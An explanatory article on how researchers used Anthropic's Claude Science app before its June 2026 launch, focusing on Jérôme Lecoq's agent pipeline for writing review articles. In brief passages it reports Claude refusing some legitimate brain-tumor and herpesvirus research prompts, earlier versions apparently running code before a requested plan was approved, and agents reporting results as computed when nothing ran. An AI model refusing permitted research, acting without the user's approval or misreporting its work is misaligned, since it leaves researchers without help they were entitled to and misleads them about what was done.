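# How research teams used Anthropic's Claude Science before its June 2026 launch

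## What is Claude Science, and how does it work?

Claude Science is a desktop app for scientific research made by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude large language models. A researcher describes a task in ordinary language, and Claude models search scientific databases, write and run analysis code, manage computing jobs, and draft figures and text. Anthropic released the app in beta on June 30, 2026, after some researchers had used it for a few months. The launch announcement, *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), describes three users: Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute; Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain tumors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF); and Manifold Bio, a company that designs drugs to reach particular tissues.

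At launch, the app was open to anyone with a Pro, Max, Team or Enterprise subscription to Claude, on macOS or Linux. On Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator had to switch it on first. Anthropic also offered discounted Team seats to academic and nonprofit labs. The subscription covers the app, but work in Claude Science counts toward the same usage limits as everything else on the plan, according to a later version of *Claude Science*, the overview page of Anthropic's documentation. Users can reach those limits quickly. Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, who described trying the app on launch day in *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026), used up a five-hour allowance with two prompts and spent about $50 more on extra usage. Turner still thought this very cheap for the time it saved.

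Anthropic later added a Windows version. The company has since stopped offering the standalone app for download and is moving Claude Science into Claude, according to a notice at the top of its *Run on a remote Linux server*.

Claude Science is an app, not a model. Quartz (2026), citing Anthropic, reported that at launch it ran on existing Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Science (beta)*, the app uses whichever models the subscriber's plan includes, with the same safeguards. These safeguards are filters that make Claude refuse some biology requests or pass them to a different, less capable model, so biologists can encounter them in the app as they can in ordinary chat.

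The models behind Claude Science have changed since early access. Anthropic (2026) mentions sessions on Claude Opus 5 in August and on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September in its release notes. Anything the early users reported therefore reflects older models. It also reflects an older version of the app, but there is little public information about how the software changed during early access, because the release notes begin on launch day.

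### One request, from question to figure

In this invented example, a biologist wants to see how active the gene for albumin is in different human tissues. (Albumin is a blood protein that the liver makes, and biologists call a gene's activity its expression.) The biologist also wants the chart to include the lab's own measurements, which are in a spreadsheet.

The biologist opens a session, a single conversation thread, then types the request and points to the folder that holds the spreadsheet. The message goes to the coordinating agent. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as code and databases. The coordinating agent is the one the user talks to, and it plans the work.

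Before it can open the spreadsheet, the app shows a permission card that names the folder, and the biologist allows or denies access. A second card appears when Claude proposes to run code, as Anthropic's *Get started* describes. According to the *Glossary* in Anthropic's launch-day documentation, an approval can apply once, for the conversation, for the project, or everywhere. Users can revoke a standing approval later. The app has asked for permission less often since October 21, when Anthropic made an automatic mode the default wherever it is available. In this mode, the app can run code and query databases without asking about every step.

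Claude then "might choose" to propose a plan before starting multi-step work, according to Anthropic's *Core concepts*. For albumin, the plan might have four steps: find the gene's identifier, find a suitable public dataset, put the public and private measurements on one scale, and draw the chart. The biologist can approve the plan or ask for changes, but cannot edit its text directly. In its list of changes for August 7, Anthropic wrote that Claude "now waits" for approval before running code when a user asks for a plan, which suggests that earlier versions sometimes ran code without waiting. In Turner's launch-day test, which involved collecting and analyzing data on threatened species, the app presented a plan for approval and then worked for about two hours without intervention, mostly waiting for a database to deliver the data.

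Once the plan is approved, the coordinating agent can start sub-agents, which each handle one part of the task and work in parallel. One might look up albumin in Ensembl, a genome database, while another searches GEO, a public archive of gene-expression datasets. The biologist can open each sub-agent's transcript. For a question this small, the coordinating agent might well do everything itself, and users can turn delegation off.

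Claude then writes code in Python or R, two programming languages common in science, and runs it in a kernel, a live process that keeps data in memory between steps. If the biologist decides halfway through to leave out the fetal samples, the code can drop them without loading the dataset again. This saves seconds on a single chart and much more time on a dataset of millions of cells. Turner's analysis ran in an R notebook in the browser, with a few hundred lines of code that Turner could also run by hand.

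The code runs inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can read, change and contact. By default, it can reach only the sites that supply software packages, the databases behind the app's built-in connectors, and anything else the user or their organization has approved.

When the chart is ready, Claude saves it as an artifact. Artifacts are saved outputs such as figures, tables, notebooks and manuscripts, and each version of each one carries a provenance record of how it was made. In its documentation on artifacts, Anthropic lists what the record holds:

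- the conversation around the moment of saving
- a script that should reproduce the result
- a log of every command that ran
- the software environment, with the version of every installed package
- any findings from the reviewer agent

If the script and the log disagree, Anthropic advises trusting the log. A colleague could use the record months later to find out which dataset the albumin chart's liver bar came from and how the code scaled it. If that bar is so tall that the others are hard to read, the biologist can pin a comment to the axis asking for a logarithmic scale. Claude then edits the figure's code and saves a new version, keeping the old one.

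In the last step, a separate reviewer agent compares what Claude reported with the record of what ran. If Claude's summary puts albumin expression in the liver at 5,000 times the level in the kidney, but the saved table gives 500, the reviewer agent should flag the mismatch. Other examples in Anthropic's *The reviewer* include a result reported as computed when nothing ran, a citation that does not support its claim, and a reference whose link leads to a different article. According to the documentation, the findings go back to Claude, which either corrects the work or explains why the finding does not apply. Anthropic's announcement instead credits the reviewer agent with both "flagging and correcting errors".

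The reviewer agent does not rerun the analysis or judge whether the method suited the question, so an accurate plot of a badly chosen dataset could pass. On launch day, Anthropic warned in the first version of its overview page, *Claude Science*, that the check reduces errors but does not eliminate them, and told users to verify results before relying on them. Pro subscribers did not have automatic review until July 7 and have had to turn it on themselves since then.

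### Connectors, skills and forks

The sub-agents in the example reached Ensembl and GEO through connectors, which let the app query outside databases and tools. The built-in connectors cover public life-science databases. According to Anthropic's launch-day documentation, they are read-only, are on by default and don't require an account. Anthropic explains in a tutorial from the same day that a lab can also add connectors from Anthropic's partners or write its own for an internal system.

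A skill is a saved set of instructions or a pipeline that agents can reuse in later sessions. It might cover how to run a method, which tools to use and what to verify. Some skills come with the app, including a set from the chipmaker NVIDIA for running specialized biology models such as OpenFold3, which predicts protein structures. Users can also save their own. If the biologist likes the albumin chart, they can save the steps behind it as a skill, and agents can start from the same procedure for the next request, perhaps for insulin. Saving skills is the main way a lab can build its own habits and standards into the app. Users can also build specialist agents, each with its own instructions, skills and connectors.

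Anthropic said the launch collection had more than 60 skills and connectors, but elsewhere in the same announcement it used "more than 60" for the number of scientific databases. The two figures count different things, because a single connector can cover several databases. The one for genomes, for example, covers both Ensembl and the University of California, Santa Cruz, genome browser.

Forking a session means splitting it at some point so that two versions of the work can continue separately. The biologist might be unsure whether to plot the average expression in each tissue or the median, which a few extreme samples distort less. The biologist can try each in its own branch and leave the original thread unchanged. Analysts make many such choices, and forking makes it easy to check whether the answer depends on one of them.

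### Where it runs, and what leaves the machine

The app runs on the user's own hardware, which can be a laptop, a Linux machine in the lab, or the login node of a computing cluster. A cluster is a group of linked computers that a lab shares for large jobs, and people reach it through the login node. When the app runs on a remote machine, the biologist works in a browser and the files stay on the server. When it runs on a laptop, Claude can write a job script, submit it to a cluster and collect the results without extra software on the cluster, according to Anthropic's *Remote compute clusters*. Labs without a cluster can rent processors from the cloud company Modal through their own account. The albumin chart doesn't need this extra computing power, but folding a protein or processing thousands of genomes might.

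In the announcement, Anthropic promised that large or sensitive datasets "never have to leave the systems they're already on", and that the app sends Claude only the context each step needs. Files, artifacts and the conversation history do stay where they are, and Anthropic does not host them. But the Claude models run on Anthropic's servers, so anything a model reads has to go there. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data*, every request to Claude carries the conversation so far, including the user's prompts, the contents of files Claude has read, the code and its output, the results from connectors, and any images Claude has looked at. Anthropic keeps these requests as logs.

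The data sent to Anthropic depends on how the analysis is done. If Claude opens the biologist's spreadsheet to see what the columns mean, the rows it reads go to Anthropic. If the code processes the whole file locally and prints only an average for each tissue, only the averages are sent. This difference matters to a lab with unpublished or personal genetic data.

Anthropic may not train models on Team and Enterprise customers' content unless the organization allows it. For Pro and Max subscribers, training is governed by the consumer terms and their own privacy settings. Anthropic tells users to keep protected health information out of the app, because its agreement for handling such data under American health-privacy law does not cover Claude Science. It also warns against relying on the sandbox alone to protect sensitive files. For instance, code from one session can read the artifacts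 of all the user's projects. Anthropic has revised these documents since the launch, and the early users may have worked under different terms.

### Compared with a chatbot or a coding assistant

When asked about albumin, Claude Science fetches measurements of albumin expression, runs the code to analyze them and keeps a record of the work. An ordinary chatbot can explain that the liver makes albumin and may describe how to measure its expression. On its product page, Anthropic contrasts Claude Science with "general AI assistants", which it says typically can't run a pipeline, navigate scientific databases or manage jobs on a cluster.

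Claude Science differs more from a chat window than from a coding assistant. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, also writes and runs code and can use teams of agents. Anthropic announced in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Claude Code could run hundreds of parallel sub-agents in one session and verify their output before reporting back. Claude Science mainly saves researchers from having to assemble the tools themselves. It comes with database connectors, displays protein structures and genome tracks without extra software, keeps the history of every figure, and includes a reviewer agent with access to the execution log. Turner, who works with data and code, wrote of the provenance record, "Nothing revolutionary here, but some nice cohesion that my stack currently lacks."

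Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* (2026), published in August, recommends Claude Science for analysis, figures and results, and Claude Code for building production pipelines, the software that a lab or company runs repeatedly. A scientist who programs well could probably recreate much of Claude Science's setup in Claude Code, but would have to build and maintain it. A scientist who does not program may be unable to do the analysis without the ready-made version.

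## Who used it before the launch, and how do we know?

Anthropic has not published a list of the researchers who had Claude Science before June 30, 2026. The best-documented early users are Lecoq, Francis and Manifold Bio, because Anthropic described their work in the launch announcement. In *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, an article for the magazine The Scientist, Mackenzie independently confirmed that Anthropic had given Francis and Lecoq early access. Most of the other names come from testimonials on Anthropic's product page.

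| User | Institution | Reported task | Source | Early access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jérôme Lecoq | Allen Institute | Writing review articles | Anthropic, Mackenzie | Confirmed |
| Stephen Francis | UCSF | Genetic analysis of brain tumors | Anthropic, Mackenzie | Confirmed |
| Manifold Bio | Company | Choosing drug targets | Anthropic | Confirmed by Anthropic only |
| Mike Nichols | Manifold Bio | Making figures from raw data | Anthropic | Very likely |
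| Iain Cheeseman | Whitehead Institute and MIT | Analyses that need programming | Anthropic | Likely |
| Zach Stevenson | Shendure Lab | Cloning tasks and sequencing analysis | Anthropic | Likely |
| Trygve Bakken | Allen Institute | First-pass literature reviews and genomics | Anthropic | Likely |
| Elliott Sharp | Every Cure | Triage and medical review | Anthropic | Likely |
| Prasad Shirvalkar | UCSF | Not described | Anthropic | Likely |
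| Xaira | Company | Drug discovery, no details | Anthropic | Likely |
| Joseph Powell | Garvan Institute | Designing experiments, finding treatments | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Kelvin Lau | EPFL | Not described | Mackenzie | Unconfirmed |

The "likely" entries are inferred from timing. All of these testimonials were on the product page when it still offered the app only for macOS and Linux, and the news aggregator Feedbagel had copied the one from Nichols by July 1 in *Anthropic launches Claude Science*. Anyone quoted on launch day must have used the app earlier. Some of the testimonials also suggest longer use. Stevenson, for example, wrote that the app "has become a central project-focused workflow" for his research. But Anthropic does not say when any of these people started using the app, and it could have added some of the quotations in the days after the launch.

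Lau, a researcher at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), may have used the app only after the launch, as an ordinary subscriber. Mackenzie quotes Lau on how clearly the app shows its steps, but mentions early access only for Francis and Lecoq. The article came out after the launch, when anyone with a paid plan could try the app.

### When early access began

Anthropic's only public statement on the timing is that researchers worked with the app in beta "over the past few months". Counting back from June 30 suggests they started in spring 2026 or somewhat earlier.

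There is one outside clue. On March 28, a site that looks for unreleased features in AI products reported traces of a new mode in the Claude desktop app. According to TestingCatalog's *Anthropic tests Claude Operon for scientific research in biology* (2026), the mode was called Operon, after a cluster of bacterial genes that the cell transcribes together. It had a welcome screen, research sessions, saved artifacts, a planning mode and access to local files. The welcome screen suggested four tasks:

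- building phylogenetic trees, which show how genes or species are related
- designing CRISPR knockout screens, experiments that disable many genes to see what each one does
- analyzing single-cell RNA sequencing data, which shows which genes are active in individual cells
- ranking variants of an enzyme with protein language models

Operon was probably Claude Science under an earlier name. On the launch-day version of Anthropic's product page, the address behind one of the Linux download buttons contains the word "operon". All four suggested tasks also have close counterparts in the launch materials: CRISPR screen design is in the announcement, and the other three are on the product page. The tasks are common ones in computational biology, so the overlap would mean little without the download address. Anthropic did not mention Operon in the announcement, and the link between the two remains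 an inference. (A tool from the University of California, Irvine, is also called Operon, but has nothing to do with Anthropic.)

If the inference is right, much of the app existed by late March. That is consistent with testing that began around then, but it doesn't establish that anyone outside Anthropic had the app yet. Mackenzie's article confirms that the software was still changing when testers began using it. Francis recalled that, early in the beta testing, researchers asked for a "replication" button to make the AI review its own output skeptically.

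The start date matters because the models were changing too. According to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026), Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said in early May that Claude Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model with extensive biology training and that later releases had significantly more. By the launch, the app could run on Opus 4.8. Someone who started in March may have done much of their work on a weaker model than someone who started in June, and the published accounts don't identify which model produced which result.

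### What the testimonials describe

Francis's testimonial on Anthropic's product page is the most specific. It concerns bulk RNA sequencing, a method that reads the RNA from a whole tissue sample at once to see which genes are active. If a virus contaminates the sample in the laboratory, its RNA can appear in the data, and researchers might mistake it for an infection in the patient. Francis wrote that Claude Science "immediately found" such a contaminant after the group had spent "the better part of a year" on the problem.

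Anyone with the data could test this claim fairly easily by comparing the suspicious sequences with known viral genomes, then looking for the same virus in the lab's own materials. But the testimonial doesn't name the virus or the dataset, or describe what the group told Claude. What they told it could matter a lot, because after most of a year the group had probably ruled out some explanations, and mentioning them would have made Claude's task easier.

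Cheeseman, a professor of biology, said the app enabled analyses that "simply wouldn't have been feasible for me as a non-computational biologist". Cheeseman can judge whether a biological conclusion is plausible, but users who don't program will find it harder to notice mistakes in the code, so they depend more on the app's own checks.

Cheeseman was also already familiar with Claude. An earlier Anthropic article, reposted by Learn Anthropic, describes MozzareLLM, which PhD student Matteo Di Bernardo built to interpret groups of genes the way Cheeseman does. It uses Claude to identify what the genes in a group have in common and which poorly studied ones deserve a closer look. The lab therefore already had someone who could build software with Claude, but Claude Science seems to have changed how much Cheeseman could do personally.

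Nichols, a computational biologist at Manifold Bio, described going from raw data to a "publication-quality figure in a single session", with the code and conversation attached to every version. This is easy to believe because the app is designed to work much like this, and any subscriber can try it. But "publication-quality" is Nichols's own judgment, and a polished figure can still be based on a poor analysis.

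Bakken claimed less than the others, saying the app helps turn biological questions into first-pass reviews and analyses that are "ready for team critique", which leaves colleagues to check them. Sharp, the director of pipeline strategy at Every Cure, said the app's fact-checking helped the team "build confidence" in biomedical outputs, but didn't say how many errors it caught. Shirvalkar called it the most impressive AI-integrated scientific computing environment they had encountered, but didn't mention a task.

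The testimonial from Xaira, a drug discovery company, has no named speaker. It credits Claude Code and Claude Science together with shortening the path "from hypothesis to validation", so readers can't tell what each contributed. Xaira's chief executive, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, was more cautious on stage with Kauderer-Abrams in May. He expected AI to speed up drug discovery, but said, "I don't think we're going to be pushing a button anytime soon" to get a molecule ready for development. SynBioBeta's account of the conversation does not mention Claude Science.

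Powell's testimonial is the weakest evidence about the app. Powell, a professor at the Garvan Institute in Australia, credits Claude Science with "dramatically speeding up" the path from a genetic signal to a possible therapy. But Powell used nearly the same words about Claude in general in a Q&A that Anthropic published before the launch. The remark therefore seems to have started as praise for Claude rather than for the app, though Powell may well have gone on to use Claude Science.

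The product page also quotes executives from LatchBio and Helix. They describe connecting their companies' own data or tools to the app, so the two companies are better understood as partners than as early users.

### The launch event

Anthropic presented Claude Science at an invitation-only event in San Francisco on June 30. On the event page, *The Briefing*, Anthropic promised a showcase of customers from drug companies, biotech firms and research institutions, but the listed speakers do not include Lecoq, Francis or anyone from Manifold Bio.

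The outside speakers were mostly senior figures from the drug industry, including the chief executives of Novartis and Bristol Myers Squibb and the head of research at Genentech. Vas Narasimhan of Novartis also sits on Anthropic's board. Their presence does not show that their companies had early access. Bristol Myers Squibb and Genentech endorse Anthropic's products on its page *Claude for Life Science Teams*, but those statements are about Claude in general. The same page quotes a co-founder of Manifold, a company that builds AI agents for life-science research and is not Manifold Bio.

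In the main demonstration, Alexander Tarashansky, who led the development of Claude Science at Anthropic, showed it searching for drug candidates for phenylketonuria, a rare genetic disease, according to Grace Huckins's report for MIT Technology Review, reposted by Fast Feed. Huckins names no early users outside the company, and neither does Buntz (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*, a report on the event for R&D World.

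Anthropic also claimed more for Claude at the event than most of its testers did. Zubair Jandali, who leads the company's commercial team for healthcare and life sciences, said "Claude can run the work," and contrasted this with merely helping or accelerating it (MedCity News, 2026). Most of the testimonials describe researchers who got help with their work or did it faster.

### How the users were connected to Anthropic

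Anthropic has not explained how it chose the testers. Several of them, or their institutions, already had a relationship with the company.

The clearest case is the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organization in Seattle where both Lecoq and Bakken work. On February 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute would be its founding partners in life sciences. Many Allen Institute researchers were already using Anthropic's tools by then. Grace Huynh, the institute's executive director of AI applications, said Claude Code had become popular among computational biologists (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, Fortune). She wanted to use agents for specific bottlenecks, such as data analysis that can take months.

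Lecoq plausibly got the app through this partnership, but neither Anthropic nor Mackenzie says so. The partnership gives the institute some reason to want the collaboration to look productive. But the Allen Institute was not tied to one supplier. Buntz lists it, along with companies such as Amgen and Moderna, among the early users of GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI built specifically for biological reasoning. Researchers there may therefore have been able to compare the two. A published comparison would be better evidence than any of the testimonials, but Lecoq's and Bakken's public comments on Claude Science don't include one.

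The Garvan Institute has a financial tie to Anthropic, which announced a collaboration in March 2026 that included what it called a "significant investment in Claude credits" for the institute's genomics research. Powell also receives support from AI for Science, a program that has given researchers free Claude credits since May 2025, according to Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026). It is not public whether Lecoq, Francis or Manifold Bio paid to use Claude Science during early access. Whether they paid matters when judging their enthusiasm, because heavy use can be expensive and a tool looks better to people who don't have to pay for it.

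A company testing unfinished software will naturally turn to people it knows, and people who already like Claude are more likely to volunteer. Such users can be sincere, but they are a poor guide to how an average lab would get on with the app. After the launch, Anthropic invited public applications for up to 50 research projects using Claude Science, with up to $30,000 in credits. Those projects were due to run from September 1 to December 1, so their participants are a separate group from the early users.

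The number of testers is also unknown, which makes the endorsements hard to interpret. Endorsements from around ten labs would be impressive if Anthropic gave the app to 15, but would mean little if it gave the app to 500. There is no public information on how many testers stopped using it, or why.

Even the satisfied users had complaints that Anthropic left out of its launch materials. Francis told Mackenzie that Claude had refused some of the team's prompts about herpesviruses and brain tumors, and Lecoq said the AI-written reviews contained occasional mistakes. Both planned to keep using the app. Anthropic would not have featured a tester who had given up on the app in its launch announcement, and no such tester's account has become public.

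## How did a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute use it to write review articles?

Jérôme Lecoq used Claude Science to build a group of agents that read thousands of papers and write long review articles about them. By the launch, he had about 10 reviews, according to Anthropic. Lecoq is an experimental scientist who joined the Allen Institute in 2015 to image neurons in behaving mice and study how the cortex computes, according to his staff profile, *Jérôme Lecoq*.

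### Why a long review takes so long

A review article collects and interprets the published research on a question. The strictest kind is the systematic review, whose authors set the question and the search method in advance so they can't pick only the studies that suit them. Two or three researchers typically screen tens of thousands of titles and abstracts, then read the promising papers in full, extract the data and combine the results. In medicine this usually takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*.

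Many neuroscience reviews follow looser rules, but anyone writing one must decide whether studies that used very different methods are about the same thing.

Lecoq had recently worked on a review article by hand. That review, *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing* (Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues, 2025), covers the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and highlights errors in its predictions. It had 50 authors, and Lecoq submitted it to a preprint server in April 2025. A later version has seven topic sections spanning about 55 pages, followed by a plan for a new experiment, and its references start on page 99. The whole manuscript was 141 pages long, according to *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (Nejat, Maier and colleagues, 2026), three of whose four authors also worked on the review.

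Lecoq described the process in *A community-designed experiment tests open questions in predictive processing*, an essay for the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. The process began with a shared online document for planning a 2024 conference workshop, and the organizers spent hours each day reading and summarizing papers. Over the next year more than 50 scientists joined, all with full editing rights, and left more than 1,900 comments. They hit Google Docs' comment limit and had to duplicate the document to continue.

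The group spent much of its effort arguing, and comment threads often grew far longer than the passages they were about. When the group was unsure about a paper, they tagged its authors, and the lead author often replied. The review needed a glossary of several pages because the field gives narrow technical meanings to everyday words such as "prediction" and "belief".

### The pipeline, step by step

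Lecoq's system, which Anthropic calls a "computational review template", consists of about 20 custom skills. Anthropic has not published them, but one might explain how to extract a result from a paper and another how to draft a section.

The first step is reading. Sub-agents go through thousands of papers and take the central claim and the key quantitative finding from each one. They store these in what Anthropic calls an "evidence state database". An entry for an invented paper might look like this:

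| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Paper | Study 412, published in 2021 |
| Central claim | Neurons in the visual cortex respond more strongly to images that the animal does not expect |
| Key number | 30% larger average response |
| Conditions | 8 awake mice, calcium imaging |
| Location | Results section, third paragraph |

Anthropic mentions only the claim and the number. The other fields are guesses at what the writing agents would need, since "30% larger" is hard to interpret without knowing the animal and the method.

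Extracting even two items can be difficult. eLife Pathways (2026), an initiative that promotes more structured ways of sharing research, points out that authors embed their claims in a narrative and spread the evidence across figures, supplementary files and data repositories. A long paper may not have one obvious key number, so the sub-agent has to choose. If the writing agents work only from the database, they never see what was left out of it.

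Next, the pipeline writes a narrative arc, an outline of the story the review will tell, and gives each section to its own sub-agent. In the example, the sub-agent for a section on surprise in the visual cortex would find the entry for Study 412 and might write, "Neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice responded about 30% more strongly to an unexpected image than to an expected one." It would cite Study 412 at the end of the sentence.

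Within each section, other agents use the numbers in the database to draw figures that compare studies. One figure could be a chart with a row for each study and the percentage increase along the bottom. Study 412 would appear as a dot at 30, and readers could see how closely the other studies agree with it.

A chart like this makes sense only if the studies measured comparable things. Calcium imaging tracks changes in light from individual cells, while an EEG records voltages on the scalp, and the two have no obvious common axis. Nejat and colleagues argue that this variety makes conventional meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from several studies, difficult in the field.

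Lecoq's pipeline also uses what Anthropic calls actor-critic pairs. One agent creates content, and a separate reviewer agent checks that it is accurate and that its citations are faithful to their sources. If the writer turned 30% into 50%, the critic could catch the error by looking at the database entry. But if the sub-agent that read the paper had taken the 30% from the wrong experiment, the sentence and the dot would match each other and both be wrong. The critic could find this mistake only by going back to the paper, and Anthropic does not say whether the critics do that. At the time of the launch, the team was working with domain experts to improve the critics.

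### About 10 reviews, none of them public

Before Claude Science, such a review could take Lecoq's team "as many as two years", according to Anthropic. Many of the new ones are more than 100 pages long. Anthropic doesn't say what they are about, how long each one took, or which earlier review the two-year figure refers to. The one on predictive processing took about a year.

As of early December 2026, none of the reviews appears to have been made public, even as a preprint, or to have passed peer review. The pipeline's code does not appear to be public either. Five months is not a long time in academic publishing, and the team may still be checking the reviews. But until at least one comes out, nobody outside the project can judge how good they are or whether "about 10 reviews" means finished manuscripts or first drafts.

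### What the agents wrote and what people did

This is the best-documented case of drafting manuscripts in Claude Science. According to Anthropic, the agents read the papers, outlined and wrote the text, made the figures and did a first check of the citations. Lecoq built the template with the app's help and gave instructions on how to judge papers. Mackenzie reports that Lecoq's team then had to check the results carefully because Claude Science occasionally made mistakes.

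The app's records make this checking easier. "You have much more information about provenance," Lecoq told Mackenzie. A scientist who doubts the 30% figure can trace it to Study 412 instead of searching for its source.

Still, the team had a lot to check. If half of the 10 reviews are over 100 pages, those five total more than 500 pages. If a review draws on 3,000 papers, reading them at half an hour each would take 1,500 hours, or most of a working year. The team is very unlikely to have read everything the agents read, and the agents would have saved them little time if they had. It isn't public how much of the text they checked or rewrote, or whom they would list as authors.

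Other scientists divide the work differently. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) says that agents searched the literature, summarized papers and looked for counterarguments, while the authors wrote the draft themselves, used a language model for some of the revision, and read every work they cited. That last step is manageable for an ordinary article but much harder for a review of thousands of papers.

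Jack Gallant's neuroscience lab at the University of California, Berkeley, lets an AI agent write the review but runs fixed checks on it. In the lab's *literature review toolkit*, most of which Claude wrote, the user decides the scope, how to group the papers, and whether to have a written review at all. Ordinary scripts check anything that has a definite right answer, such as whether an article's permanent identifier leads to the paper the review cites. If a check fails, the review stops until the problem is fixed. These scripts catch wrong references more dependably than a critic agent does, but they can't check whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it.

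### Papers the agents could not read

According to Lecoq, the AI-written reviews covered a much wider body of work than human-written ones. This is plausible because software can keep searching long after a person would tire. *PARIS* (2026), which presents a newer multi-agent review system, cites a test of another system, TrialMind, on 100 published reviews. TrialMind's searches found 71% to 83% of the relevant studies, compared with 14% to 23% for human-written baselines.

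But Lecoq said that the AI could not access paywalled papers, which researchers usually read through their institution's subscriptions. An agent without a subscription can often read the abstract, and it might fill in a database entry from that. The Gallant Lab toolkit uses only the abstract to summarize each paper.

Abstracts are a poor substitute for full papers for judging how far to trust a result, because they present the main findings and usually leave the details of the controls to the methods section. The abstract of Study 412 would probably include the 30%, but it might not mention that three of the eight mice barely responded. Anthropic does not say how many of the thousands of papers the sub-agents read in full.

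The missing papers could also bias a review. If older work is more often behind a paywall, for example, the review will overrepresent recent results, and readers won't notice the gap if the reference list is long.

The lab could download papers from journals it subscribes to and give them to Claude, if the publishers' licenses allow it. Mackenzie describes the tension between AI and academic publishers as unresolved. Anything Claude reads also goes to Anthropic's servers. Nejat and colleagues ran smaller models on their own hardware, partly to avoid sending proprietary documents to an outside service.

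### Counting papers and weighing them

People writing a review consider how good each paper is as well as how many papers support an idea. Lecoq could instruct Claude to do this to some extent, but he told Mackenzie that it needed more work. This is probably the most serious of his reservations, because better access to papers would not fix it.

Suppose six studies test whether neurons in mice respond more strongly to unexpected images. Four small studies, with 5 mice each, find a 20% increase. Two larger studies, with 40 mice each, find no increase at all. By a simple count, the idea wins four to two, and the average increase across the six studies is 13%. But the two large studies contain 80 of the 100 mice. If every mouse counts equally, the average increase is only 4%. (Real meta-analyses usually weight studies by the precision of their estimates, which also tends to favor large ones.)

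A study's design matters as well as its size. Neurons respond less and less to a repeated image, which is called adaptation. Unexpected images are often rare, so neurons may respond strongly to them only because they have not adapted to them. If the four small studies failed to rule this out, their 20% may have nothing to do with prediction, and using 500 mice would not have helped. A reviewer who noticed this would set those studies aside and be left with an estimate of zero. But the reviewer would need to know how the experiments worked, and a database of claims and key numbers could omit that.

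To get a more informative measure than a count, Nejat and colleagues had ten language models score 31 papers on how far each agreed with three hypotheses about predictive coding, an influential version of the theory. The models used a glossary of 36 concepts the researchers had defined, and their scores were much closer to one another than would be expected by chance. On average, the scores showed support for all three hypotheses, with the weakest support for the idea that prediction errors occur throughout the brain.

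The scores also revealed outliers, the clearest being a study by Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues, whose conclusions depart from several of the hypotheses. Well-known theoretical papers were among the closest to the consensus, but theory can make a hypothesis attractive without confirming it as an experiment can. The scores are useful for finding disagreements, but they don't measure quality, so you can't tell from them whether the outlier is a flawed experiment or the best one in the set.

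One remedy is to assess quality in a separate step, as *PARIS* does with the papers it has collected before it combines their findings. Lecoq thinks the models themselves need to change. Language models write by predicting the next token, a word or a piece of one, but Lecoq said science is "about doubting the next token." He told Mackenzie that the data for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens its better attempts, will have to include the scientific method.

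Lecoq also found that people are better than the AI at connecting distant ideas, especially when the connection may be missing from its training data. The pipeline's design may add to this problem, because a sub-agent that writes only the section on the visual cortex is unlikely to notice a result in another section that undermines what it wrote.

One of the human-written review's main conclusions depended on such comparisons. Lecoq explained in The Transmitter that in many earlier studies, researchers had assumed a single mechanism produces the brain's predictions, but the reviewers concluded that the brain may switch between several depending on the context. His new reviews might contain similar insights, but outsiders can't read them to check.

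### How a similar system did in formal tests

Go, Ly and colleagues (2025) tested LiRA (Literature Review Agents), a system that resembles Lecoq's in several ways. One agent drafts an outline from up to 50 references, and others write the subsections in parallel, at about 1,000 words each. An editor agent improves the style without changing the facts. A reviewer agent can send a weak outline or section back for up to three rounds of revision. Unlike Lecoq's pipeline, LiRA does not build a database of findings or draw figures from one.

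The team tested LiRA on 125 computer science reviews and 125 reviews from ScienceDirect, the article platform of Elsevier, where several of the researchers work. They gave LiRA the references from each human-written review and had it write its own version. They scored its citations from 0 to 1, deducting points for irrelevant or invented citations and for missing necessary ones.

| System | Computer science reviews | ScienceDirect reviews |
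|---|---|---|
| A single prompt | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| MASS-Survey | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| AutoSurvey | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| LiRA | 0.76 | 0.73 |

All four systems ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini, so the differences come from how each system organized the work. This gives some support to Lecoq's approach of dividing a review among specialized agents. LiRA also had its agents cite papers by their full titles while drafting, because a number is easier to attach to the wrong paper. But even a score of 0.76 leaves room for many bad or missing citations. GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model, far weaker than the Claude models available during early access, so Lecoq's pipeline may well do better.

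Three subject experts also compared samples from 30 of the computer science reviews and preferred LiRA's to the human-written ones. This is encouraging, but each sample contained only a title, an outline and part of a section, which isn't enough to tell whether a whole review reaches the right conclusion. LiRA also has no step for judging whether the underlying studies are biased.

Go and colleagues also tested whether a critic is too lenient toward text from its own model. They replaced the reviewer agent's model with one from a different developer, and the scores barely changed, but they noted that they could not tell from their measures how much of the bias this removed. The same question applies to Lecoq's critics, because the writers and critics in Claude Science are all Claude models.

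Other tests have checked conclusions. *PARIS* also describes LUMEN, a system of 11 agents whose results matched published meta-analyses on the direction of the effect for 13 outcomes, at a median cost of $22.65 per review. But a review can get the direction right and the size badly wrong, as the simple count did in the mouse example.

### A database instead of a document

LiRA imitates the way people write reviews, and Lecoq's pipeline broadly does too. In a 2025 comment article in Nature, Sam Reynolds, Lynn Dicks, Rebecca Smith and Bill Sutherland proposed a different use of AI. According to a summary by the University of Cambridge, where they work, they want a network of living evidence databases that AI would keep up to date under human oversight. The databases would continuously collect and screen new studies, remove compromised ones and recalculate the results.

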